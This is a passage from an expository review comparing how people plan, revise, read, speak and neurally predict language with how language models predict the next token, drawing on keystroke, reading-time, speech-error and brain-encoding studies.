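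A writer who starts a sentence quickly may not have planned all of it. Roeser and Torrance suggest that a writer may need only the idea for a clause, the grammar of the first phrase and the first content word to begin. They draw partly on *Advance planning in written and spoken sentence production* (Roeser, Torrance and Baguley, 2019), which compared writing and speech by having people describe pictures. In both, people seemed to need the grammar of the opening phrase before they began, but could find that phrase's second noun later. Writers could therefore plan much of a typed sentence almost word by word, within an idea they have already chosen. Researchers can't tell from logs what a writer has ready during a short gap, but they can look for it by recording brain activity as people type.

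In earlier research, writers who glanced back at their text seldom read it for long, and their eyes more often jumped between separate words. Chukharev and colleagues think these glances help writers remember what they were about to say, because an idea can fade while someone searches for a word. In Spanish, where the students had to search more, they looked back before 11% of words instead of 4%. That fits the explanation, although they may have been checking their Spanish. If the explanation is right, the text so far helps determine the next words, as it does in a language model, but partly by reminding the writer of a message formed earlier.

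### Going back

People change a great deal as they type. The students' English essays averaged 668 words, and the logs contain about 205 edits per essay, or about one for every three words. In the data behind *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), people revising existing abstracts of computer science papers made 236,033 edits in 869 sessions, about 270 per session. These figures don't measure how much text the writers deleted or moved, because a single edit may remove anything from a letter to a whole paragraph.

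*Writing Traits* (Dux Speltz, Roeser and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which the vast majority of revisions were minor corrections to words, even among university students. Fixing a typo is weak evidence of whether the writer had a plan. In the essays that Tian and colleagues collected, higher scores went with a smaller share of deletions and a larger share of insertions, but good typists may have fewer slips to delete.

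Large changes are rarer but matter more here, and how often people make them depends partly on what they think revising means. First-year college students tend to correct spelling and grammar and ignore the organization. After Hayes and David Wallace gave such students eight minutes of instruction in what experienced writers do, the students revised much better.

A language model writing in a single pass can't do what Wendy did, because it can only add to the end of the text. A person can write the ending first and then work out how to reach it.

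### Writing to find out what to say

Some writers start without knowing the ending. Dux Speltz and colleagues contrast accounts that two novelists gave in *The Paris Review*. John Irving planned meticulously and knew what he was going to say before he started. Joan Didion developed her fiction from a first sentence, and the structure emerged later.

Authors may make their writing process sound tidier in interviews than it is, but logs also show lasting differences between writers. Dux Speltz and colleagues had 30 students write three essays each, at least a week apart. They measured how much the students paused, revised, looked back and added text somewhere other than the end, and used these measures to sort the 90 sessions into three groups. Sixteen of the students stayed in the same group all three times, far more than expected by chance. So there may be no single order in which people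 write.

Writers can discover part of their message as they write, which also challenges the idea that the message is finished before formulation begins. Hayes notes that the psychologist David Galbraith suggested that putting thoughts into words can bring out dispositions the writer had not expressed before. One of Hayes and Flower's participants had planned to write about individual freedom, the impact of technology and attitudes toward scientific analysis. After considerable work, he realized that the three topics were connected and put them under one heading.

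Young children's essays come even closer to a language model's loop. Hayes wrote a computer program to imitate one common type. The program generates a comment about a topic, adds it to the text, sometimes makes it the new topic, and then stops or repeats. It might produce: "I like Ann because she has a dog. The dog chases our cat. The cat sleeps on my bed." Each sentence follows from the one before, but nothing in the program brings the essay back to Ann. In the essays Hayes analyzed, texts with a main topic and subtopics became the most common type after sixth grade. To imitate those, the program needed a list of unfinished topics to return to.

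All of this evidence concerns ideas and sentences, which are much larger than tokens. Didion could have known how her current sentence would end without knowing where the story was going. The least forward-looking writers Hayes and Flower describe "never seem to look beyond the next sentence", which is still further ahead than the next token.

Set phrases are a better candidate for word-by-word production. Someone who has typed "as a matter of" hardly needs to think about *fact*. Perhaps each word prompts the next out of habit. But people may also store the phrase as a unit, and so choose the last word together with the first. Fast typing at the end of the phrase would fit either explanation. In *Typing as a window into chunking in language*, Blumenthal-Dramé and McConnell (2026) had people copy phrases and report that the larger unit affects how people type its parts. That favors storage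 as a unit, but people in a copying task are given the words in advance, so the experiment can't show how much of ordinary writing works this way.

### Models that revise

The contrast between appending and going back applies to a single pass, but language models now often work in many passes. A program can keep a draft in a file, give the model the file as input, and carry out the editing commands the model writes, such as inserting five sentences after the first. The model still produces its tokens in order, but its commands can change any part of the draft at any point. Reasoning models also write long working notes before they answer, where they can try out a plan and drop it.

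Likewise, a keystroke log gets longer when a writer deletes a word, because each press of the backspace key adds an entry. The ability to revise therefore no longer separates people from models, but they may still differ in what they change and whether the changes help.

*Reflection or Re-Generation* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) tests this directly by giving people and five models the same tasks twice, the second time with their first answers in view. The three tasks were to infer a film rating from a review, find the reasoning behind a given answer to a math question, and answer questions about the timing of events.

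| Task | People, first and second attempt | Relative change in the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Film ratings (squared error, lower is better) | 2.43, then 2.00 | 5% to 29% worse |
| Math reasoning (accuracy) | 83%, then 88% | 1.8% worse to 0.6% better |
| Timing of events (accuracy) | 38%, then 40% | 3% worse to 2% better |

The main models date from 2024 and early 2025, but GPT-5.2 did no better on the math task, where its accuracy fell from 84.2% to 83.1%. In a separate test, two of the older models revised up to five times and gained almost nothing after the first round.

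The models revised wrong math answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, but the new answers were often wrong too. When the researchers told a model that its answer was wrong, it found the right one 17% to 41% of the time, depending on the model. Guessing among the other three options would succeed 33% of the time.

Tao and colleagues argue that a model rereading its own answer gains no new information and so can't reduce its uncertainty. That can't be the full explanation, because the people received no new information either and still improved. Thinking longer about the same facts can help, as it does when checking a sum. The wording of the task also mattered. The task was to agree or disagree with an earlier answer, and the film ratings worsened less when the researchers told the models to change an answer only if they found a specific error. Only about 10 to 15 people worked on each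 task, and nobody had to revise an essay.

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, compared how students and language models revised the same essays. In 2021, 86 students had written about self-driving cars, received comments from an expert, and revised their drafts. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. They measured the change in vocabulary on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that two texts use the same words equally often and higher scores mean that they share fewer words. The students' revisions mostly scored 0.2 to 0.3. Claude Haiku averaged 0.48, and GPT-5 mini scored nearly three times as high as the students. The models also made large changes in meaning, in much the same direction, whereas the students' changes were small and varied in direction.

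Even when told to make minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56%. One student concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". When asked to correct only the grammar, Claude Haiku removed *perhaps* and added a condition about implementing the cars efficiently.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the students knew what they had meant to say and the models had to infer it from the draft and the comments. A human editor might also have changed more than the students did. Translation is a closer comparison, since post-editors routinely revise drafts that aren't their own. In *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026), human post-editors changed 52.2% of the segments, and the models changed 87% to 99%. People were also slightly more likely to revise a segment if it was too literal, while the models tended to leave literal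 segments alone and rewrite freer ones. Those correlations are very weak, about 0.03 for people and −0.10 for one of the models, so the difference in how much they rewrote is the firmer result.

Models may also tend to suggest different kinds of changes than people do. *Writing as a testbed for open ended agents* (2025) compared the improvements that people and three models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, suggested for the same documents. The models mostly proposed adding or explaining something. People were more willing to criticize and cut the text.

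## How predictability shapes reading and speaking, from 2001

Even when speakers have a message and a rough plan, they may find it easier to say a word that the previous words make likely, just as readers may find such a word easier to read. Researchers have measured both effects, but they know more about readers, because in a reading experiment everyone sees the same words and nobody has to work out what a speaker meant to say.

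### Surprisal and reading time

In 2001, the linguist John Hale proposed that the effort of reading a word is proportional to its surprisal. Effort should then grow by the same amount every time a word's probability halves, whether from one in 2 to one in 4 or from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000. Hale obtained the probabilities from a parser, a program that keeps track of the grammatical structures a sentence might turn out to have.

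Roger Levy explained in 2008 why effort might follow surprisal. In his account, a reader considers several structures at once, each with its own probability, and every new word shifts those probabilities. Suppose there are three structures with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the next word rules out the first. The other two rise to 0.6 and 0.4. Both have doubled, so the shift amounts to one bit. The word had a probability of 0.5, because it fitted only the second and third structures, so its surprisal is also one bit. Levy showed that the size of the shift equals the word's surprisal however many structures there are.

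To test the theory, researchers need a reading time and a probability for every word. In self-paced reading, people press a key to reveal each word, and the time between presses counts as the reading time. In eye tracking, a camera records how long the eyes rest on each word. According to *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025), researchers would need many millions of participants to compare two unlikely words with a cloze test. Language models avoid this problem and can use much more context than counts of short word sequences.

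Studies of ordinary text have supported the theory. In 2013, Nathaniel Smith and Levy found that reading time rose linearly with surprisal over a million-fold range of probabilities. In 2023, Ethan Wilcox and colleagues found the relationship in 11 languages. The effect is small, usually a few milliseconds per bit. At four milliseconds per bit, a word with a probability of one in 1,000 takes about 36 milliseconds longer to read than one with a probability of one in 2. Readers typically look at a word for 200 to 250 milliseconds.

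Slower reading at an unlikely word doesn't prove that the reader had predicted anything, because the word may be harder to fit into the sentence once it has appeared. The same difficulty could explain the stronger brain responses to unexpected words. Reading times also can't show whether readers learn from their surprise, as they would have to if they shared a language model's learning objective.

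### Sentences that mislead the reader

*The old man the boat* is a complete sentence meaning that old people crew the boat. Most readers take *man* for a noun, when it is the verb, and get stuck at the second *the*. Psychologists call these garden-path sentences. Surprisal theory predicts a delay, since few sentences continue this way, but readers slow down much more than it predicts. Marten van Schijndel and Tal Linzen reported this gap in 2021 after converting surprisal into milliseconds, and Kuan-Jung Huang and colleagues confirmed it with 2,000 readers in 2024. At four milliseconds per bit, a word would need 25 more bits of surprisal to cause an extra delay of 100 milliseconds, which means it would have to be about 33 million times less probable than a word that caused no extra delay.

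Oh and Linzen suspect that language models have too much memory to be misled. A model may keep both readings of *man*, while a person settles on one. If so, surprisal theory could still hold, because the next word has almost no probability for a reader who has dropped the correct structure. Alternatively, readers may do extra work, such as going back and reconstructing the sentence, which no word probability would capture, however human-like the model.

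### Guessing the next word

Readers' own guesses are a more direct test of how well people predict. In 1951, Shannon had people guess a text one letter at a time. In one version, they kept guessing until they got each letter right. The first guess was right for 79 of the 102 letters and spaces in one passage. Shannon used the number of guesses to estimate that a letter carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information. It would carry about 4.8 bits if the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely.

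In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) tested people on the task that language models train on. On a website, 60 people guessed each token in random passages of web text, seeing the correct token after each guess. They got 29% of their 18,530 guesses right. GPT-3 got 56% right on the same text, and even GPT-Neo-125M, with less than a thousandth as many parameters, did better than every person.

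Practice didn't help much. Seven people guessed more than 500 tokens each, which took about five hours, and scored between 26% and 32%. Unfamiliarity with tokens explains part of the gap between people and models, which shrank considerably when the researchers kept only whole-word tokens. But this filter also removed many rare names, which models predict better than people do.

Other studies found similar human scores. Shlegeris and colleagues cite one in which 50 people guessed the words of a podcast and got 28% right, compared with 36% for GPT-2. In another, from 1997, eight people who could see the words on both sides of a gap supplied the missing word only 26% of the time.

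The training loss is surprisal, however, so a fairer measure than correct guesses is perplexity, which is two raised to the power of the average surprisal in bits. A predictor with a perplexity of 12 is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among 12 equally likely tokens. On the Pile, a large public collection of text, three of the models scored as follows:

| Model | Top guess correct | Perplexity |
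|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-125M | 48.3% | 29.3 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 54.7% | 17.8 |
| GPT-J-6B | 58.0% | 12.5 |

People can't list their probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so a second experiment asked them for comparisons. Each of 54 participants saw the beginning of a text and two candidate tokens. One came from the original, and GPT-2 small had generated the other. Participants chose one of 11 probabilities, from 1% to 99%, that a given candidate was the original. With enough comparisons, researchers can work out the probability that people give the true token y in context c:

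h(y | c) = 1 / Σ r(x, y | c)

Here r(x, y | c) is how likely people find token x divided by how likely they find token y, and the sum runs over every token x in the vocabulary, including y. In the cat sentence from earlier, suppose people judged *floor* 0.37 times as likely as *mat*, and *roof* 0.14 times as likely. The probability of *mat* would be 1 / (1 + 0.37 + 0.14), or about 0.66. The researchers estimated the sum from a sample of tokens and assumed that everyone has the same probabilities in mind.

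After 1,640 comparisons, people's estimated perplexity was higher than that of the language models, and higher than Shannon's results would suggest. Shannon's range corresponds to a perplexity of 7 to 60 per token, according to *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, an earlier post by Buck, Fabien and Lawrence about the same experiments. But people may be worse at stating probabilities than at predicting words, and the method heavily penalizes those who misjudge their own confidence. Some participants also found the scoring hard to understand.

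In *Human predictions of spoken language are more accurate and better aligned*, Botch and Finn (2024) had 150 people listen to a story and another 150 read it word by word at the same pace, and occasionally asked both groups to guess the next word. Listeners guessed more accurately than GPT-2 XL. Readers also scored higher than GPT-2 XL, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08), as could the difference between listeners and readers (p = 0.29). The researchers tested only content words and picked them partly by how well or badly GPT-2 XL had predicted them, so the scores don't show whether people or the model would do better on ordinary running text. On that kind of text, models beat the people that Shlegeris and colleagues tested.

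Commenters on Buck and colleagues' post objected that the brain may predict words well without making those predictions available for a guessing game. Similarly, the visual system may anticipate what the eyes will see next even if people couldn't guess it in a game. The lack of improvement after five hours of practice counts somewhat against this objection, but five hours is short compared with the years people spend learning chess or Go. Another commenter suggested that people predict the gist of what is coming and ignore details of phrasing, which strongly affect perplexity.

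People write more coherently than GPT-2 did, although models of about that size guess tokens better than people do. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that writing coherently requires only one good continuation, while low perplexity requires good probabilities for all the plausible ones. People's writing ability therefore probably doesn't come from skill at next-token prediction, unless the brain's actual predictions are far better than the guesses people make in these games.

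### Why better predictors fit readers worse

For years, researchers found that the better a language model predicted text, the better its surprisal matched human reading times. From around 2022, studies of larger models found the opposite. Oh and Linzen show both trends by testing a wide range of models on two sets of reading times. In one, people pressed a key to move through articles and short stories. In the other, eye trackers recorded people reading newspaper editorials. In both sets, the fit between surprisal and reading times improves with predictive accuracy up to a point and then gets worse.

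Researchers attribute part of the mismatch between models and readers to how much models retain from training. Many readers don't know that Elvis Presley was born in Tupelo, so they can't predict *Tupelo* at the end of a sentence about his birthplace, but a large model can. By the age of 12, an English-speaking child has met at most 100 million words, while developers trained Llama 3 on as many as 15 trillion. In an earlier analysis, models predicted proper names much better than readers did, and the gap grew with the size of the model. In another study, researchers trained models on biology and physics textbooks. Some of this training brought the models closer to readers who knew the subject, but too much took them further away.

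Models also have a nearly perfect record of the preceding text. When a passage appears twice, a model gives the repeated words probabilities near one. People read the passage faster the second time, but not nearly as fast as they would if they remembered every word. Language models fail to predict how much readers slow down at *ate* in a nested sentence such as *The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt*. People also sometimes accept *The keys on the table is rusty*, apparently because *table* interferes with their memory of *keys*. Models make far fewer errors of this kind.

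Oh and Linzen therefore propose making models less superhuman by training them on less text and weakening their access to earlier words. Some evidence supports this approach. Models trained on less data fit reading times better, and so do models that receive only a few recent words or give recent words more attention, though the findings on attention are mixed. For training data, Oh and Linzen point to the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition to train models on 100 million words or fewer, about 40% of them from speech to children or texts for children. Such models learn a good deal of grammar, but nobody yet knows whether training on so little text also reduces their excess memory.

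If a model with limited memory closely matched people's reading times, that would support the idea that people form expectations from the same kind of evidence as language models. It would be weaker support for the idea that people learn by predicting, because the researchers would have chosen the memory limits to fit the reading times, and a model trained on a different objective might fit them too.

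### Completing someone else's sentence

Larger models match people better when people have to come up with the word themselves. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) compares Pythia models, which come in different sizes trained on the same data, with people's completions of 3,085 unfinished sentences. At least 100 people completed each sentence. After "He hated bees and feared encountering a", people most often offered *hive*, followed by *swarm*, *bee*, *nest* and *wasp*. A model with 160 million parameters ranked *swarm* and *bee* highest but put *new* third. The third and fourth choices of a model with 2.8 billion parameters were probably the first pieces of *hive* and *wasp*.

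Even the best model, a 2.8-billion-parameter version trained on data without duplicates, gave probabilities that correlated with the cloze probabilities at only 0.49. Words that three-quarters of people supplied received a probability of only about 0.25. Jacobs and McCarthy (2020), in *The human unlikeness of neural language models in next-word prediction*, had already found that three models gave too little probability to people's guesses, especially to content words.

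The test sentences may partly explain why size helps here but hurts with reading times. Psychologists had made them up, and nearly all were 7 to 10 words long, so a large model gained little from its stored facts or its ability to use distant words. Jacobs and Grobol also found that larger models depend less on familiar word sequences. The correlation between a model's predictions and simple counts of sequences of up to five words fell from 0.57 for a 70-million-parameter model to 0.44 for the 2.8-billion-parameter one. They argue that larger models are better at finding words that make sense, which is what people do in a cloze test, but less sensitive to the low-level patterns that help readers recognize a word. Their largest model is small by current standards, so the improvement might not continue in models hundreds of times larger.

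A cloze test is an unusual kind of language production because the participants have no message of their own. They only continue what somebody else began, as a base model does. A closer fit in this task may therefore be weak evidence about people who are expressing their own message.

### Why predictable words are shorter

In conversation, people say predictable words faster and less distinctly than unpredictable ones. In 2009, Alan Bell and colleagues found that the duration of content words, such as nouns and verbs, depended on how well the following word predicted them, not on the preceding word. Only the most common function words, such as *the* and *of*, showed a clear effect of the preceding word. The result for content words is harder to reconcile with a next-word account of speaking, in which each word is predicted only from the words already spoken.

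One explanation is that speakers hurry through a word when they have the next one ready and stretch it when they need time to find the next one. Bell and colleagues thought a predictable word might simply be easier to retrieve, whether the words that predict it come before or after it. Either way, speakers would need some access to what they are about to say.

Upadhye and Futrell set out to measure the influence of later words more carefully. In the sentence "It's not against the law to send alligators through the mail", the words before *send* allow many other verbs, including *drink*, *dream* and *gamble*, but few of them fit the words after it. The usual measure of this influence, backward predictability, is the probability of a word given only the words after it. It ignores the earlier words, which the speaker has already said.

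Their alternative is called conditional pointwise mutual information, or conditional PMI:

conditional PMI = log [p(word given past and future) / p(word given past)]

It measures how much the later words add to what the earlier words already reveal. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and one nat means that the later words make the word about 2.7 times as likely. The probabilities in this table are invented, but the sentences are theirs:

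| Sentence | Probability given past | Probability given past and future | Conditional PMI (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It's not against the law to *send* alligators through the mail | 0.01 | 0.40 | 3.7 |
| I went to the post office to *send* packages through the mail | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.4 |
| She poured the *gin* into her laptop | 0.05 | 0.01 | −1.6 |

In the first sentence, the later words make *send* 40 times as likely, so the value is the natural logarithm of 40, or about 3.7. In the second, the post office already makes *send* likely, so the later mention of the mail adds little. In the third, the value is negative because *gin* is a plausible thing to pour, but the later mention of the laptop makes it less likely.

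The measure is symmetric, so if "alligators through the mail" makes *send* 40 times as likely, *send* also makes that ending 40 times as likely. A high value therefore can't show whether the speaker chose *send* to suit a planned ending or chose the ending to suit *send*.

### The durations of 435,795 words

For their first study, Upadhye and Futrell used 435,795 words from Switchboard, a collection of recorded American telephone conversations, leaving out passages in which speakers corrected themselves. To estimate word probabilities, they trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on a separate collection of video calls. An ordinary autoregressive model can't use later words to predict an earlier one, so Upadhye and Futrell moved a random word in each training utterance to the end and marked where it belonged. The model could then use the words on both sides to predict the missing one.

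They fitted two regressions to the durations. One measured the influence of later words with conditional PMI, and the other with relative backward predictability, which is log p(word given future) minus log p(word given past). Both regressions controlled for the speaker's age, sex and speech rate. The table gives the change in duration, in milliseconds, for a one-unit increase in each factor. For the first three factors, the unit is one step on the logarithmic scale.

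| Factor | With relative backward predictability | With conditional PMI |
|---|---|---|
| Overall frequency of the word | −23.7 | −24.2 |
| Predictability from the past | −3.1 | −1.9 |
| Predictability from the future | −32.6 | −37.8 |
| Number of syllables | +88.6 | +88.3 |

Words took less time to say when they were common, when they were predictable from the words before them, and especially when they were predictable from the words after them. The coefficients may exaggerate the difference between the effects of earlier and later words, because one unit may be a bigger change for a typical word on one measure than on another. But adding either measure of predictability from later words clearly improved the fit. The log-likelihood, a measure of how well a regression accounts for the data, rose by 3,363 with relative backward predictability and by 1,857 with conditional PMI. Including both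 measures raised it by another 122. The researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the analysis on 27,832 words with a control for the ends of spoken phrases, where people slow down.

Unlike Bell and colleagues, they found that content words were shorter when the preceding words predicted them, too. In a version that treated the two classes separately, a one-unit increase in conditional PMI went with content words being about 34 milliseconds shorter and function words only 4. The results may differ because Bell and colleagues used counts of neighboring word pairs, while GPT-2 takes in far more context. In the newer data, GPT-2's probabilities predicted durations better than pair counts did, although Cassandra Jacobs and colleagues argued in 2025 that very short contexts may be enough.

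These results are hard to explain if speakers choose each word without any idea of what follows, but speakers don't need a detailed plan to produce them. Someone who wants to talk about mailing alligators would find *send*, *alligators* and *mail* easier to retrieve, even before choosing the later words. Habit could also contribute, because people may have a shortened way of saying a familiar phrase as a whole.

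### Which wrong word slips out

In the second study, on word choice, Upadhye and Futrell found 773 cases in Switchboard in which a speaker said one word and immediately replaced it with another of the same grammatical category. One speaker said "if people start becoming having chronic illness", and another said "take accumulate your sick leave". The replacement is a good clue to the word the speaker wanted, which people who collect slips of the tongue often have to guess.

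For each error, the researchers asked why the speaker said that word rather than any other in a vocabulary of 14,116. They fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each property of a word changes its odds of being the error. The properties included the word's distance from the intended word in meaning and in sound. The intended word would have a distance of exactly zero, making it too easy to tell apart from the errors, so they added random noise to its meaning and sound. The noise also represented the speaker's uncertainty about the word.

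| Property of a word | Coefficient | Odds of being the error, per unit increase |
|---|---|---|
| Overall frequency | 0.849 | × 2.34 |
| Predictability from the past | 0.200 | × 1.22 |
| Conditional PMI with the future | −0.627 | × 0.53 |
| Distance from the target in meaning | −2.340 | × 0.10 |
| Distance from the target in sound | −0.427 | × 0.65 |

Speakers were more likely to say a word by mistake if the previous words predicted it, and less likely if it suited the words to come. For example, a speaker who was imagining the old guard of the Soviet government rolling over and disappearing first said *military* instead of *government*. Both words fit the beginning of the sentence, but *government* fit the rest better, with a conditional PMI of 0.86 compared with 0.25 for *military*.

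This time conditional PMI did better than relative backward predictability, raising the log-likelihood by 20.7 compared with 13.8. Using both measures brought no significant further gain. Upadhye and Futrell suggest that a speaker's choice of word depends on past and future context together, while duration reflects the combined effects of several stages of planning.

In their interpretation, what came before leads speakers toward words that come easily, and speakers' goals and plans limit this effect. When speakers make too little use of their plans, they say an easy but unsuitable word. This fits an experiment in which Mark Koranda and colleagues (2022) found that people under time pressure often chose a common word over a more accurate but rarer one. In this interpretation, prediction like a language model's is one of several influences on human speech.

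The negative effect of the future is weaker evidence for planning than it looks. The speaker said "chronic illness" after replacing *becoming* with *having*, so the ending would suit *having* even if the speaker had planned nothing beyond the verb when the slip occurred. The selection of cases could also contribute, because the study included only errors that speakers corrected, and speakers are probably less likely to correct a wrong word that fits the rest of the sentence. Uncorrected slips would help to separate these explanations, but researchers would need another way to work out the intended word.

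### Whether a language model could show the same pattern

A standard language model does roughly the same amount of work for each token, so it has nothing quite like a shortened word. Its errors are easier to compare with human errors. A model reproduces half of the human pattern because it draws each token at random according to probabilities based on the preceding text. If it draws an unsuitable token, that token will more often be one that the preceding text made likely.

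The influence of the future is harder to identify. A network might represent where a sentence is going before it produces the next token. If it represented an ending about the mail, it could raise the score of *send* and lower the score of *dream*. But unlike a speaker, the model has only the text to work from, so its probabilities given the past would already include the effect of any such plan. To measure that effect separately, researchers would need to estimate predictability with a second model that doesn't share the plan, much as Upadhye and Futrell did with speakers.

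A high conditional PMI in the finished text wouldn't be enough either, because a model that drew *send* by chance and only afterwards generated the words about the alligators and the mail would produce the same sentence with the same PMI.

The words that follow a mistake could be more informative. The speaker who said "getting your model renosed" used *model* too early, then put the displaced *nose* in its place. Researchers could replace one of a language model's tokens with a plausible alternative and examine the continuation. If the model had no plan, the rest of the sentence should suit the new token. If the continuation kept returning to what the model would otherwise have written, and the earlier text alone didn't make that ending likely, the model had probably prepared some of it in advance.

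## Whether listeners' brains predict the next word, from 2021

A stronger brain response to an unlikely word, like slower reading, may mean only that the word is hard to fit into its context. The best-known response is the N400, a change in electrical activity that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word begins and is larger for unexpected words. The review *Linguistics and human brain* reports that surprisal reliably predicts such responses. *Neural recordings of continuous speech reveal robust signatures of prediction* found effects of expectation at the level of sounds, words and sentences in second-language learners of English, as earlier work had in native speakers.

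Unlike reading times, brain recordings also cover the moments before a word arrives. If the brain predicts the word, some trace of the word might already appear in its activity. Since 2021, researchers have looked for such traces by comparing brain activity with language models' embeddings.

### Fitting an encoding model

The recordings come from three main methods. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures blood oxygen in small cubes of brain called voxels, typically every 1.5 or 2 seconds, so one scan covers several words. Electrocorticography (ECoG) uses electrodes that surgeons have placed on the brains of patients with epilepsy. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. ECoG and MEG can track activity millisecond by millisecond.

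To fit an encoding model, researchers play someone a story, give a language model the transcript, and take each word's embedding from one of the model's layers. For each voxel or electrode, a regression then finds the weights w that minimize

Σ (y(t) − w · x(t))² + λ × Σ w²

Here y(t) is the brain activity at time t, x(t) is the embedding of the word at that time, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. An embedding may contain 768 numbers or more, and without the penalty the regression could fit noise. For fMRI, researchers also include embeddings from several seconds earlier, because blood oxygen responds slowly.

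The researchers then use the weights to predict activity in recordings held back from the fitting. The correlation between predicted and actual activity is often called the brain score. It can't reach 1, because the recordings contain noise unrelated to the story. Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023), in *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, estimated the highest achievable score, or noise ceiling, by predicting each listener's activity from the average activity of other people who heard the same story. Their best score for GPT-2 was 0.23, or 60% of the ceiling. The embeddings therefore accounted for only about 5% of the raw signal's variation (0.23 squared).

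### Three studies that favored prediction

In *The neural architecture of language*, Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021) compared 43 language models with three existing sets of brain recordings. In the first, nine people in one experiment and six in another read short passages in an fMRI scanner. In the second, five patients with ECoG electrodes read eight-word sentences, and in the third, five people listened to stories in an fMRI scanner. Models that were better at predicting the next word tended to match the recordings more closely. GPT2-XL, with about 1.5 billion parameters, matched them best, and in one set it accounted for 100% of the variation that wasn't due to noise. Even models with random weights did surprisingly well, so the network's design itself seemed to resemble the brain in some way.

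Schrimpf and colleagues took the results as evidence for predictive processing in the brain. The broader theory, predictive coding, holds that the brain constantly predicts what comes next and learns by correcting its errors. A brain score can support at most the claim about prediction because, like a reading time, it can't show whether anyone learned from an error.

Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, looked directly in listeners' brain activity for words they had not yet heard. Nine patients with ECoG electrodes listened to a 30-minute podcast without being told to predict words. A separate group of 50 people had guessed the words of the same podcast, in the experiment that Shlegeris and colleagues cite. GPT-2's most probable word matched the group's most common guess 49% of the time, and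 the probability it gave the actual word had a correlation of 0.79 with the share of people who guessed that word. The correlation fell to 0.46 when GPT-2 was given only the last two words.

For the main test, the researchers used static embeddings, which give a word the same vector wherever it occurs. A GPT-2 embedding would have been harder to interpret because it also contains information about earlier words, which the listener has already heard. A word's static embedding fit brain activity best 150 to 200 milliseconds after the word began, but it also fit better than chance up to 800 milliseconds before the word, while the patient was still hearing earlier ones.

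Goldstein and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that the early signal arose only because neighboring words are related. They replaced the embeddings with random vectors, one for each word in the vocabulary, and removed word pairs that occurred more than once. The early signal remained. When GPT-2 predicted a word wrongly, brain activity before the word contained information about the word it had predicted, and activity afterwards contained information about the word the patient heard. Activity before a word was also higher when GPT-2's prediction was more certain, while activity about 400 milliseconds after the word began was higher when the word was surprising.

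Caucheteux and colleagues tested whether the brain looks further ahead than one word. They used fMRI recordings of 304 people listening to stories, and gave the regression the embeddings of later words along with that of the current word. The gain in brain score is

F(d) = R(current word and later words up to distance d) − R(current word)

where R is the brain score. The gain was largest when the window of later words ended eight words ahead, about three seconds of speech. At that distance the score rose by 23%, so a score of 0.10 would become about 0.12. Random vectors in place of the later words brought no improvement. Areas toward the front of the brain tended to do best with more distant words than areas near the auditory cortex. When the researchers separated grammar from meaning, the gain from meaning peaked at eight words and the gain from grammar at five.

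If these gains reflect prediction, listeners would be anticipating the rough meaning of the next several words, whereas GPT-2 is trained to predict only the next token. Caucheteux and colleagues trained GPT-2 further to also predict its own internal representation of the word eight places ahead. Its fit to activity in frontal and parietal areas then improved by a little over 2%.

### A good fit without prediction

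The trouble with the argument from brain scores is that prediction may be only one of many ways to arrive at useful features. Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, collected 97 kinds of representation from language models, translation models and programs that label grammar or names. They tested how well each one fit the fMRI activity of five people who had listened to about five hours of stories. Then they compared the brain scores with three other abilities:

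| What the representation is good at predicting | Correlation with brain score |
|---|---|
| The next word | 0.85 |
| The other 96 representations | 0.86 |
| The internal features of an English-to-German translation model | 0.78 |

The first row is the same kind of result that Schrimpf and colleagues reported. If it showed that the brain's aim is to predict the next word, the third row would show that the brain's aim is to translate English into German, although none of the listeners spoke German fluently. Antonello and Huth suggest that a representation with a lot of general information about language will do well at all of these tasks, and that next-word prediction happens to be a good way to learn such a representation.

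They also compared the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small. Later layers predict the next word better, but the ninth fit the brain best. When they used the ninth and twelfth layers together, the twelfth explained nothing significant beyond what the ninth did in any part of the cortex. They argue that if some area of the brain held a prediction of the next word, the twelfth layer should have explained something extra there, because it is closest to the model's own prediction.

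This second argument is weaker than the first. The last layer prepares scores for some 50,000 tokens, and a brain could predict without storing its predictions in a similar format. Antonello and Huth find it plausible that people predict concepts instead of exact words, and they accept that fMRI may be too slow or coarse to detect predictions. But they object that a theory compatible with any result on next-word prediction is hard to test. They present all this as a reason not to count brain scores in favor of predictive coding, not as evidence against it.

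Models trained on other tasks also fit brain activity. *Neural Language Taskonomy* (2022) compared features from ten language tasks. According to the summary of its results in *Ensemble of Task-Specific Language Models for Brain Encoding* (2023), features from working out which words refer to the same thing were among the best at explaining readers' brain activity, while features from paraphrasing and summarizing did better for listeners. But the readers and listeners had different texts and experimental conditions, so the difference between them may not mean much.

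In *Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction* (2022), the researchers altered GPT-2 and its input to separate several possible reasons for the fit. Some of the fit remained after they controlled for information about individual words and for how well the model predicted the next one, which suggests that the model and the brain share information about combinations of words. But all the versions had originally learned by next-word prediction, so the result can't show whether that training was necessary for the fit.

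### Sentence length and slow signals

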